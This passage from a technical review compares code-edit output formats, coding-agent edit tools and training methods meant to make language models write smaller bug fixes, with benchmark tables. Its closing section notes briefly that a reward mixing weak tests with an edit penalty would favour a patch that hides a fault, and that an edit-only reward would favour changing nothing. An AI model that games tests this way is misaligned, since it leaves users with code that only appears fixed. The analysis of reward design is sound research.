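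A format can also be too restrictive to allow the needed fix. *SWE-Tester* (2026), which trains models to write tests that reproduce reported bugs, avoids formats that can only insert or replace functions, because those formats can't change an import or a global constant. It uses search and replace instead of unified diffs because models often get line numbers wrong.

### Correctness in each format

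Cheng and colleagues compared formats by training a separate copy of the same base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on each one, using the same edits. The table shows how often the resulting code passed the tests. The bug-fix score covers the 164 Python functions that Muennighoff and colleagues broke by hand. The average includes this score and four others, for tasks such as editing code on request.

| What the model writes | Bug fixes | Average of five scores |
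|---|---|---|
| Whole program | 65.8% | 57.1% |
| Unified diff with three lines of context | 39.6% | 33.2% |
| Similar diff, located by its text instead of line numbers | 44.6% | 45.1% |
| Old lines in one block, then new lines | 65.9% | 54.4% |
| Search and replace | 67.0% | 55.9% |
| Old function in full, then new function | 67.6% | 57.3% |

Unified diffs did far worse than whole programs, and adding line numbers to the input raised their score on bug fixes by only 2 points. Removing line numbers from the diff itself raised the score by 5 points, and separating the old lines from the new ones added another 21. In the separated layout, the model copies the old block and then writes its replacement, which resembles an old-to-new prompt.

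Cheng and colleagues attribute the weakness of ordinary diffs to pretraining. They argue that disconnected fragments are unnatural output for a model trained mostly on well-formed code. The small advantage of whole functions over blocks of lines fits this explanation, as does D4C's success with whole functions. But the formats in the third and fourth rows of the table contain much the same fragments in a different order, so fragmentation can't explain the 21-point gap between them. Mixing old and new lines seems to be a separate difficulty.

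Models can fix fewer bugs when they're restricted to writing part of a program. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on JavaScript commits, it fixed 66.1% of a set of bugs by writing whole programs, 63.8% by writing whole functions and 56.6% by writing blocks of lines.

The results also show why a low rate of failed patches can be misleading. Diffs with line numbers nearly always applied, because the software followed the numbers without checking the surrounding code. A linter, a program that looks for faults in code without running it, then found extensive damage in the edited files. Diffs that used matching text to locate the edit failed to apply more often, usually because the model had quoted too little text to identify one place.

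In *Diff-XYZ*, Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025) tested how well models write diffs when they don't also have to find a bug. They gave models the old and new versions of 1,000 real files and asked only for the diff between them. The table shows how often applying the model's diff to the old file produced the new one exactly.

| Model | Unified diff | Search and replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 95% |
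| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50% | 7% |

Search and replace did better for every model in the table except the smallest GPT model. Wrong line numbers can't explain much of the gap, because the software used them only to choose between several possible places for an edit. In a separate run, 97% of GPT-4o's unified diffs were well formed but only 58% could be applied, probably because the lines it quoted didn't match the old file. Current models are much more capable than these and may make fewer such mistakes.

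The advantage of search and replace counts against the idea that models simply do best in the formats they saw most in pretraining. As Glukhov and colleagues point out, the unified diff is the most common format, so models are more likely to have seen it. Familiarity from later training does matter, though. OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 to write the company's own patch format, V4A. When the prompt asked for a unified diff without describing one, GPT-4.1 wrote V4A in more than half of its answers.

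### How coding agents apply edits

Coding agents use different edit formats. According to *The V4A Diff Format* (2026), Claude Code requires the search text to match exactly one place, while OpenAI's Codex finds the place from lines of context and gradually accepts looser matches. Looser matching allows edits with small copying errors to go through, but it also increases the risk of changing the wrong place. OpenAI offers the same kind of patch to developers who use GPT-6 Astra. The model proposes the changes, and the developer's application applies each one and returns the result.

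Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, uses one model to draft a change and another to merge it into the file. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Bölük, 2026) cites Cursor's finding that rewriting the full file works better than search-and-replace edits for files under 400 lines. If the merging model rewrites the full file, the text outside the edit is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

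Bölük also tested 16 models with three editing tools. He planted mechanical bugs in files from React, a JavaScript library, and checked whether each agent restored the original file. One tool used OpenAI's patch format and another used search and replace. Bölük designed the third, which adds a short code computed from each line's content:

```
11:a3|        if v < best:
```

To edit a line, the model gives its number and code. It doesn't have to copy the old text, and the software rejects the edit if the line has changed since the model read it.

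The patch format did worst for nearly every model. Half of Grok 4's patches failed to apply, as did 46% of GLM-4.7's. Grok Code Fast 1 succeeded on 6.7% of tasks with patches and 68.3% with tagged lines. For most models, tagged lines did at least as well as search and replace. Bölük was testing his own tagged-line format, and each task description named the affected function and the kind of fault, which made the repairs easier.

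This benchmark comes closer than the other comparisons to measuring unneeded edits, because an agent that fixed the bug but also added an input check would not restore the original file. But that agent would get the same score as one that never fixed the bug, so the experiment can't show which format leads to smaller changes.

Training a model on one editing tool may make it worse with others. In *Better Models*, Ronacher (2026) investigated failures in Pi, an open-source coding agent whose edit tool accepts a list of replacements. Two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added invented fields such as "requireUnique" to their edits, and Pi rejected those edits. Older Claude models didn't do this. When Ronacher continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time, although the old and new text were correct in every failed edit he inspected.

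Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained these models in Claude Code or something like it, where the software silently discards unknown fields. A malformed edit would then still earn a reward. Anthropic hasn't published enough about its training to confirm this. A strict mode removed the failures in his tests, apparently by stopping the model from choosing any token that the tool's definition doesn't allow. If Ronacher is right, post-training can strongly influence which formats a model writes reliably.

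#### Choosing a format for each model

Aider, an open-source coding tool, uses different formats for different models. Aider's *Editing format* recommends whole files for lesser-known models because that format is the easiest to write. *Edit formats* calls whole-file output slow and costly, and says unified diffs were mainly for GPT-4 Turbo, an old OpenAI model that often wrote comments in place of code.

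*Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo less lazy*, a post from the same project, reports that switching from search and replace to a simplified unified diff raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a test of such laziness from 20% to 61% and cut the number of tasks with placeholder comments from 12 to 4. Glukhov and colleagues found the opposite ranking for most of the models they tested, so a format that suits one model can be a poor choice for another.

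### The cost in tokens

People often choose restricted formats to save time and money, since a model that writes fewer tokens finishes sooner. Liu took known correct edits, rather than a model's output, and calculated how many tokens each edit takes in each format.

| Format | Python bug fixes | JavaScript bug fixes | Edits to long prose documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 54 | 104 | 695 |
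| Unified diff | 55 | 83 | 67 |
| Search and replace | 38 | 61 | 45 |

For the short Python functions, a unified diff was slightly longer than the function because it needs a header and context lines. For the long documents, it took about a tenth as many tokens as the full document. Search and replace was always the shortest of the three formats, but 11 of its 97 edits changed the wrong place because the search text appeared more than once. Liu's software always replaced the first match. A tool that required a unique match would have rejected these edits.

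The reduction in output on real tasks can be modest. On 80 editing tasks with more than 300 tokens of input code, the model that Cheng and colleagues trained to replace whole functions wrote an average of 547 tokens, compared with 648 for whole programs, and passed about as many tests. When they trained it to choose whichever of the two formats was shorter, the average fell to 482.

Larger models often chose the wrong format when prompted to pick the shorter one. GPT-5 chose correctly in 56.5% of cases, and in 24.2% of cases its choice used over 50% more tokens than necessary. The trained 7B model chose correctly 91% of the time.

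### Speculative editing

Speculative editing speeds up whole-file output by using the old code as a draft. A model normally needs one pass through its network for every token it writes. But given a guess at the next ten tokens, it can check them all in a single pass, because it can compute predictions for every position in a known text in parallel.

To make its guess, the software searches the prompt for the last few tokens the model wrote. If the model has just written `def largest(values):`, the software finds that line in the old file and proposes the tokens that follow. The model accepts them up to the first one it would not have written, writes its own token there, and the software searches for a new match. In the example file, the model would accept long stretches of draft before and after the faulty operator.

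To estimate the benefit, *QiMeng-PRepair* assumes that the model accepts each drafted token with the same probability *R*. With *K* tokens in the draft, every pass produces at least one token, a second if the model accepts the first drafted token, a third if it accepts the first two, and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is therefore

1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *R*^*K* = (1 − *R*^(*K*+1)) / (1 − *R*)

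The paper then approximates *R* by 1 − *D*, where *D* is the edit cost, the number of changed lines divided by the number of lines in the buggy program. This gives

relative throughput ≈ (1 − (1 − *D*)^(*K*+1)) / *D*

Recall the ten-line function that averaged the values above a limit. The minimal patch changes one line, so its edit cost is 0.1. The model's repair changed one line and added five, which gives 0.6. With a draft of 10 tokens, the formula gives

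(1 − 0.9¹¹) / 0.1 ≈ 6.9 for the minimal patch, and

(1 − 0.4¹¹) / 0.6 ≈ 1.7 for the larger repair.

By this estimate, using a draft would make the model almost seven times as fast at writing the minimal repair but less than twice as fast at writing the over-edited version, which is also longer.

The formula probably exaggerates the difference. Nine of the 15 lines in the larger repair are copies of old ones, so the model might accept about 60% of the draft rather than 40%, which would raise the result from 1.7 to 2.5. The formula also assumes that whether the model accepts one token doesn't affect whether it accepts the next, and that checking ten tokens takes no longer than writing one.

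Measurements in the same paper show a smaller effect. Before extra training, a 7-billion-parameter model repaired Verilog programs at 24.3 tokens per second and accepted 50% of the drafted tokens. During training that rewarded only correctness, the edit cost rose above 0.6, and the resulting model generated 15.9 tokens per second and accepted 26%. A version trained with a penalty for large edits generated 28.2 tokens per second and accepted 60%. In Python, the three speeds ranged only from 28.2 to 31.5 tokens per second.

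Speculative editing weakens the speed argument for diffs because it makes copying unchanged code fast, but it doesn't prevent the model from changing that code. The model can reject any drafted token to which it assigns a lower probability than another token, and with greedy decoding its output is the same as it would have been without the draft.

In Copy-as-Decode, a format Liu proposes, the model would fix the example file by writing an instruction to copy lines 1 to 10, then the corrected line 11, then an instruction to copy lines 12 and 13. The software would insert the copied lines itself, so the model couldn't alter them. Liu calculates that this could speed up code repairs by a factor of at most 3.4 in Python and 4.2 in JavaScript.

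The model still has to choose the right lines, and small mistakes often ruin the edit. When Liu randomly shifted the start and end of each copied range by up to one line, only 15% of edits came out exactly right. A model with 1.5 billion parameters never reproduced the correct Python program at first. After a little training, it did so in 12–17% of attempts, which is still far too low for practical use.

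## Training models to make smaller edits

Training could make small edits a model's normal response. By contrast, an instruction to keep the original code has to be included in every prompt, and a restricted output format doesn't change the model's tendency to rewrite. Researchers have tried penalising extra edits during reinforcement learning and fine-tuning models on better examples of repairs. The models they trained had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026.

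### A reward that penalises extra edits

Zhu and colleagues made the reward depend on the size of a repair as well as the tests, by subtracting the excess edit distance, *e*:

reward = 0.1 − *e* for a repair that passes the tests

reward = −0.2 for a repair that fails them or isn't valid code

A minimal patch scores 0.1. The invented repair from earlier, which corrected one operator and added five unneeded lines, had an excess of 0.40, so it would score −0.30. Returning the bug unchanged would score higher, at −0.2. Any working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores below a failed one. If the bug is a single wrong token in a 100-token function, a repair that also inserts 44 tokens exceeds that threshold. In a 33-token function, inserting 15 tokens is enough, about the length of two short input checks.

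This reward would rate a working repair with an excess above 0.3 below a failure. That looks wrong, because most users would rather have a repair that is larger than necessary than a program that doesn't work. About a quarter of the working repairs that Zhu and colleagues collected from leading models had an excess above 0.3.

Training, however, uses the reward only to compare 16 attempts at the same bug. When several attempts are small working repairs, they score well above the rest, and it hardly matters whether large repairs or failures score lowest.

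The ranking does matter for bugs the model rarely fixes. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts fail and the other passes with an excess of 0.40. The average reward is about −0.206, so the working repair is 0.094 below average and each failure is 0.006 above it. Training would then discourage the only attempt that worked. This was probably rare in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, because their model could already repair about three quarters of similar programs. For harder bugs, it would be safer to give every working repair a higher reward than any failed one.

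### Four training methods on the same bugs

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 4,141 Python programs, each with one to ten injected bugs. They tested it on the same types of bug and on 20 new types, such as swapping "min" for "max" or "break" for "continue". They compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the reference repair token by token.
- Rejection-sampled fine-tuning has the untrained model write eight repairs per program, then trains it on the three smallest that pass.
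- Direct preference optimization, or DPO, takes the smallest and largest working repairs from such a set and makes the smallest more likely relative to the largest.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write new repairs throughout training and scores them with the reward above.

The last column of the table shows the change in the model's score on LiveCodeBench, which tests writing programs from scratch. The untrained model scored 32.6%.

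| Method | Pass@1, familiar bug types | Pass@1, new bug types | Excess edit distance, new bug types | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Supervised fine-tuning apparently taught the model to undo particular kinds of bug. It made very few excess edits on new kinds, but this was measured only on the repairs that worked, which were fewer than half. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning also trains the model to predict repairs token by token, yet its pass rate held up on new kinds of bug. The main difference is that the model wrote those training repairs itself. So the collapse in supervised fine-tuning's pass rate on new kinds of bug probably came from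 training on mechanically generated reference repairs, not from fine-tuning itself.

Of the three methods that still worked on new bug types, reinforcement learning produced the smallest edits, and it was the only method that didn't reduce general coding ability. A second comparison, with one bug per program, shows the improvement more clearly because it includes the untrained model. Reinforcement learning reduced the excess from 0.089 to 0.024, while Pass@1 barely changed, from 74.5% to 75.3%. DPO reduced the excess further, to 0.013, but its Pass@1 fell to 64.0%.

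Reinforcement learning used 16 attempts per program, twice as many as DPO, but this doesn't seem to explain its advantage. With eight attempts, it still reached 76.3% Pass@1 on new bug types, with an excess of 0.030. But Zhu and colleagues didn't tune each method thoroughly, so better settings for DPO might close some of the gap.

#### What each part of the reward does

Zhu and colleagues also trained the model with different versions of the reward and tested each on the new bug types.

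| Reward | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.68 |
| Edit distance only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.28 |
| Edit distance and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.77 |
| Correctness and edit distance | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.19 |

Including cognitive complexity in the reward backfired, producing more complex repairs than a reward for correctness alone. Zhu and colleagues think the measure is too coarse for such small bugs.

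The high pass rate when the reward uses edit distance alone is surprising. The researchers attribute it to how they built the bugs, which means a correct program can be reached with minimal edits. But returning the buggy program unchanged takes even less editing than the reference repair, so if the reward had ignored the tests completely, the best strategy would have been to repair nothing. The edit-only reward therefore probably still penalised failed repairs in some way.

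#### Real bugs in Java

The trained models also made smaller edits when fixing bugs that people had written in a programming language the training didn't include. On Defects4J bugs confined to a single method, training reduced the average number of tokens the 4-billion-parameter model changed from 51.9 to 35.3, and its excess from 0.114 to 0.060. A 14-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074. Pass rates hardly changed, but they were very low, at about 7% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one, so the result covers only the easiest of these bugs.

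### Penalising size only after repairs work

*QiMeng-PRepair* describes a reward that never ranks a working repair below a failed one. The model also creates its own training data. For each programming task, it receives a correct program and writes 32 buggy versions. Software picks the four versions whose most similar pair is as different as possible, and drops any that still pass the tests. The method needs correct programs and tests, but no collection of real bugs.

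The model then attempts each repair several times. If the share of attempts that pass is below a threshold, *α*, a working repair earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, as in ordinary training on tests. Once the share reaches *α*, each working repair *i* instead earns

*R*ᵢ = 1 − *β* × σ((*D*ᵢ − mean of *D*) / (standard deviation of *D*))

*D* is the number of changed lines divided by the number of lines in the buggy program, and the mean and standard deviation cover only the working repairs in the group. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets the maximum penalty. The formula compares working repairs with one another rather than with a reference patch, so it could be applied to bugs whose minimal patch nobody knows.

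The best settings for Python were *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.05. The penalty is at most 5%, but GRPO magnifies its effect. For example, if a group contains eight working repairs of the ten-line averaging function, four that change one line and four that change six, the reward is 0.987 for each small repair and 0.963 for each large one. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns this gap into advantages of 1 and −1.

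If one of the large repairs had failed, the small repairs would have an advantage of 0.41, the three remaining large ones 0.34 and the failure −2.6. Training would encourage both kinds of working repair but favor the small ones only slightly. The penalty has a strong effect only on bugs that the model already repairs almost every time.

The table compares the two Qwen2.5-Coder models before and after this training. The last column is again fix_1@1 divided by Pass@1.

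| Model and language | Pass@1 | fix_1@1 | Passing repairs within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Python | 86.3% → 91.2% | 60.7% → 81.6% | 70% → 90% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% → 68.7% | 36.7% → 68.1% | 64% → 99% |
| 3B, Python | 53.8% → 79.1% | 33.7% → 68.0% | 63% → 86% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% → 52.6% | 34.1% → 37.4% | 74% → 71% |

Pass rates were about the same as or higher than with correctness-only training, and the 7B model's repairs became smaller instead of larger. This version changed only the two faulty lines in the rounding function that the correctness-only version had rewritten and broken.

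The 3B model's Verilog repairs didn't get smaller, perhaps because it repaired only about half of these bugs and therefore rarely reached the threshold. The 7B model's 99% may be inflated, because the Verilog test programs came from the same dataset as the training programs, and language models had planted the bugs in both. The Python test is more demanding because people wrote its bugs by hand.

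The threshold may not be necessary. With *α* set to zero, so that the penalty applied to every working repair, the 7B model reached 90.7% Pass@1 and 81.7% fix_1@1 in Python, almost the same as with the threshold. The threshold might matter more for a weaker model. Raising *β* to 0.25 lowered both scores, to 88.8% and 77.9%.

Training also made the 3B model's attempts less varied. The share of Python bugs it repaired at least once in ten tries fell from 86.5% to 81.1%. The drop matters little to someone who wants one answer, but it could hurt a tool that generates many candidate repairs and tests them all.

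### Learning from pairs of old and new code

The simplest way to get a small repair from a fine-tuned model is to generate many and keep the smallest that works. *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* (Shirafuji, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 220-million-parameter model on students' wrong programs and the same students' corrected versions. For each new program, the model generated 100 candidates, and the researchers kept the working one closest to the original. At least one candidate worked for 92% of the programs, and the closest working one differed from the student's code by an average of 6.8 characters. The students' own corrections averaged 10.8 characters, though the students may also have tidied other parts of their code.

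Generating and testing 100 candidates is slow, so later researchers have tried to get a small repair on the first attempt.

#### Marking the faulty lines first

*Less is More* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AdaPatcher that splits the task between two models. The first model receives a failed test and a record of how the variables changed during the run, then predicts which lines are faulty and marks them. The second receives the marked program and writes the repair. The researchers trained the second model partly on marks that might be wrong, so that it wouldn't rely on them completely.

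Consistency was measured as the share of lines in the repaired program that were unchanged from the original. The trained version of CodeLlama-7B could mark bugs for other models as well as for itself.

| Model that writes the repair | Model that marks the bug | Tests passed | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | none | 28.1% | 51.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B, AdaPatcher training | CodeLlama-7B | 32.0% | 57.2% |
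| GPT-4o | none | 62.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 63.3% | 50.1% |
| GPT-4o | CodeLlama-7B | 67.6% | 48.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | none | 53.6% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 52.0% | 68.9% |

The results for GPT-4o and Claude are the most informative, because neither model was trained for this task. Marking the faulty lines first nearly doubled the share of lines GPT-4o kept and doubled Claude's, with little change in how many repairs worked. This supports the idea that models rewrite partly because they haven't located the bug. But the marks also show the second model which lines to change, so they may act partly as an instruction not to change the others.

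AdaPatcher's final training stage was meant to teach the model to prefer small edits, but it raised consistency only from 56.8% to 57.2%. One likely reason is that each training pair contrasted a correct repair with few changes and an incorrect one with many, so the model could learn to prefer correct repairs without learning to prefer small ones. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by using DPO pairs in which both repairs work. When they trained Qwen3-4B on these pairs with AdaPatcher's variant of DPO, it reached an excess of 0.064 on new bug types, but its Pass@1 was 71.8%, lower than with reinforcement learning.

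#### Giving copied tokens more weight

PAFT, the method that Yang and colleagues developed, changes the training loss instead. Software aligns each buggy program with its correction and finds the stretches they share. In the corrected program, tokens in those stretches get a weight *w* of 2 and all other tokens a weight of 1:

loss = (sum of *w*ₜ × loss on token *t*) / (sum of *w*ₜ)

Each pass through the data starts with small corrections and moves to larger ones. Training computes the loss on both the answer and the prompt, which contains the buggy program, whereas ordinary fine-tuning computes it only on the answer.

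DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B fixed more bugs in tests on Defects4J when the weight of the copied tokens was doubled. This wasn't an obvious result, because the doubling leaves the corrections with a smaller share of the answer's total weight. In the 110-token function with two wrong tokens, their share falls from 1.8% to 0.9%, which might encourage the model to copy the bug as well. The edit distances below are in characters and cover only patches that passed the tests.

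| Version of the model | Pass@1 | Mean edit distance | Median edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.8% | 143 | 113 |
| Untrained, asked for the minimal change | 8.3% | 149 | 105 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.1% | 94 | 74 |
| AdaPatcher | 5.9% | 112 | 61 |
| PAFT | 10.1% | 81 | 42 |

On the bug where "break" should have been "continue", the model trained with PAFT changed only that word. Choosing the smallest working patch from ten attempts by the untrained model gave patches that averaged 96 characters, so selection alone didn't make patches as small as the PAFT model's ordinary output.

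The weight seems to matter a lot. The mean edit distance was 111 characters with a weight of 1, 81 with a weight of 2 and 107 with a weight of 4. Only about one attempt in ten passed the tests, so each mean depends on few bugs, and chance may account for part of the difference.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which puts no extra weight on copied tokens, also made edits much smaller. On a set of short Java functions, it reduced Qwen3-8B's mean edit distance from 258 characters to 76, while PAFT reduced it to 69. The training set had only 1,535 pairs of old and new versions. Since so few examples had such a large effect, a plausible reason models rewrite too much is that their earlier training included too few such pairs. The result doesn't show whether pretraining or instruction tuning was responsible for the shortage, because the models had been through both before fine-tuning.

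#### Training for many kinds of edit

In *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits*, Aggarwal, Singh and colleagues (2025) aimed to make models better at editing in general. They had GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B write about 127,000 flawed programs in eight languages, along with improved versions and requests for the changes. They added a similar number of real commits, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on this mixture and called the resulting models NextCoder.

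The training method is meant to preserve what the model already knows. It updates all the model's weights, but after each pass through the data it keeps only the largest 5% of changes and resets the other weights to their original values. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on repairing short Python functions rose from 73.8% to 81.1%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 70.1%. Its score on writing new code fell from 85.4% to 84.8%, compared with 79.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

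These tests mainly measured whether the edits worked, not how much code they changed. The training data may even encourage large edits, since many of the requests are for faster or more maintainable code. NextCoder shows that a model can learn to edit without losing other abilities, but it isn't evidence that training on more edits makes a model's edits smaller.

### Preference or missing skill

A model might over-edit because it prefers large repairs or because it can't find small ones. Zhu and colleagues tried to tell these apart by limiting how much training could change. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small adapter beside each of its large matrices. For a matrix *W* with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices:

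*W* + *BA*, where *B* is 4,000 × *r* and *A* is *r* × 4,000

The original matrix has 16 million numbers. At rank *r* = 64 the adapter has 512,000, or about 3% as many, and at rank 1 it has 8,000.

With rank 64, reinforcement learning gave an excess of 0.051 and a Pass@1 of 79.7% on new bug types, about the same as training the whole model. Rank 16 was enough for the full pass rate, but the excess rose to 0.087, and with rank 1 it was 0.166. Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is largely a preference and not a new coding skill.

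The adapter result alone is fairly weak support for this. Small adapters can also teach skills. PAFT uses them too, and it raised the share of bugs a model could fix. If the preference were very simple, a rank-1 adapter might also have captured more of it.

*QiMeng-PRepair* provides a better test because it includes repeated attempts. Before training, the 7B model repaired 72.7% of the Verilog bugs at least once in ten tries, but it produced a repair no larger than the reference patch for only 54.3%. After training, it repaired almost the same share in ten tries, 72.8%, but a single try now produced a repair that small 68.1% of the time.

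Training didn't enable the model to fix more bugs, which is what we would expect if it changed a preference. But it did produce small repairs for some bugs that had received only large ones in ten earlier tries. The model may already have been capable of those repairs but very unlikely to write them, or it may have become better at finding the faulty line. The second explanation would fit the improvement in GPT-4o and Claude when a model marked the bug first. A short preservation clause also shrinks edits without any training, which suggests that preference is the larger part of the explanation.

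### From short functions to repositories

Training on short functions with injected bugs is easy to score, because undoing the injected change is almost always the smallest edit that works. In a real repository, the smallest edit that passes the tests may be a bad one. Suppose a function crashes on an empty list that a function in another file should never have produced. A one-line check that returns zero would pass a test for the crash but hide the real fault. Fixing the cause might take 20 lines in two files. A reward that combines weak tests with an edit penalty would favour the check, and none of these experiments would reveal the problem.

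The model also has less to find in these experiments than an agent does in a repository. It receives the faulty function, or in PAFT's case the faulty file, and returns one corrected version. An agent has to decide which files to open and may edit several of them over many steps. None of these studies measured whether training on functions would make such an agent over-edit less. Zhong and colleagues used a two-part reward to reduce the extra edits that models make to code written by other models. That setting is closer to how teams with several assistants work, but their tasks were also single functions.

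A model trained to keep edits small might also leave the job half done when someone asks for a large reorganisation of a program. Zhu and colleagues checked that their model could still write new programs, but not that it would still rewrite an old one when asked. Researchers could add such requests to the training set, and reward the model for carrying them out in full, to test whether it can learn to match the size of its edit to the request.
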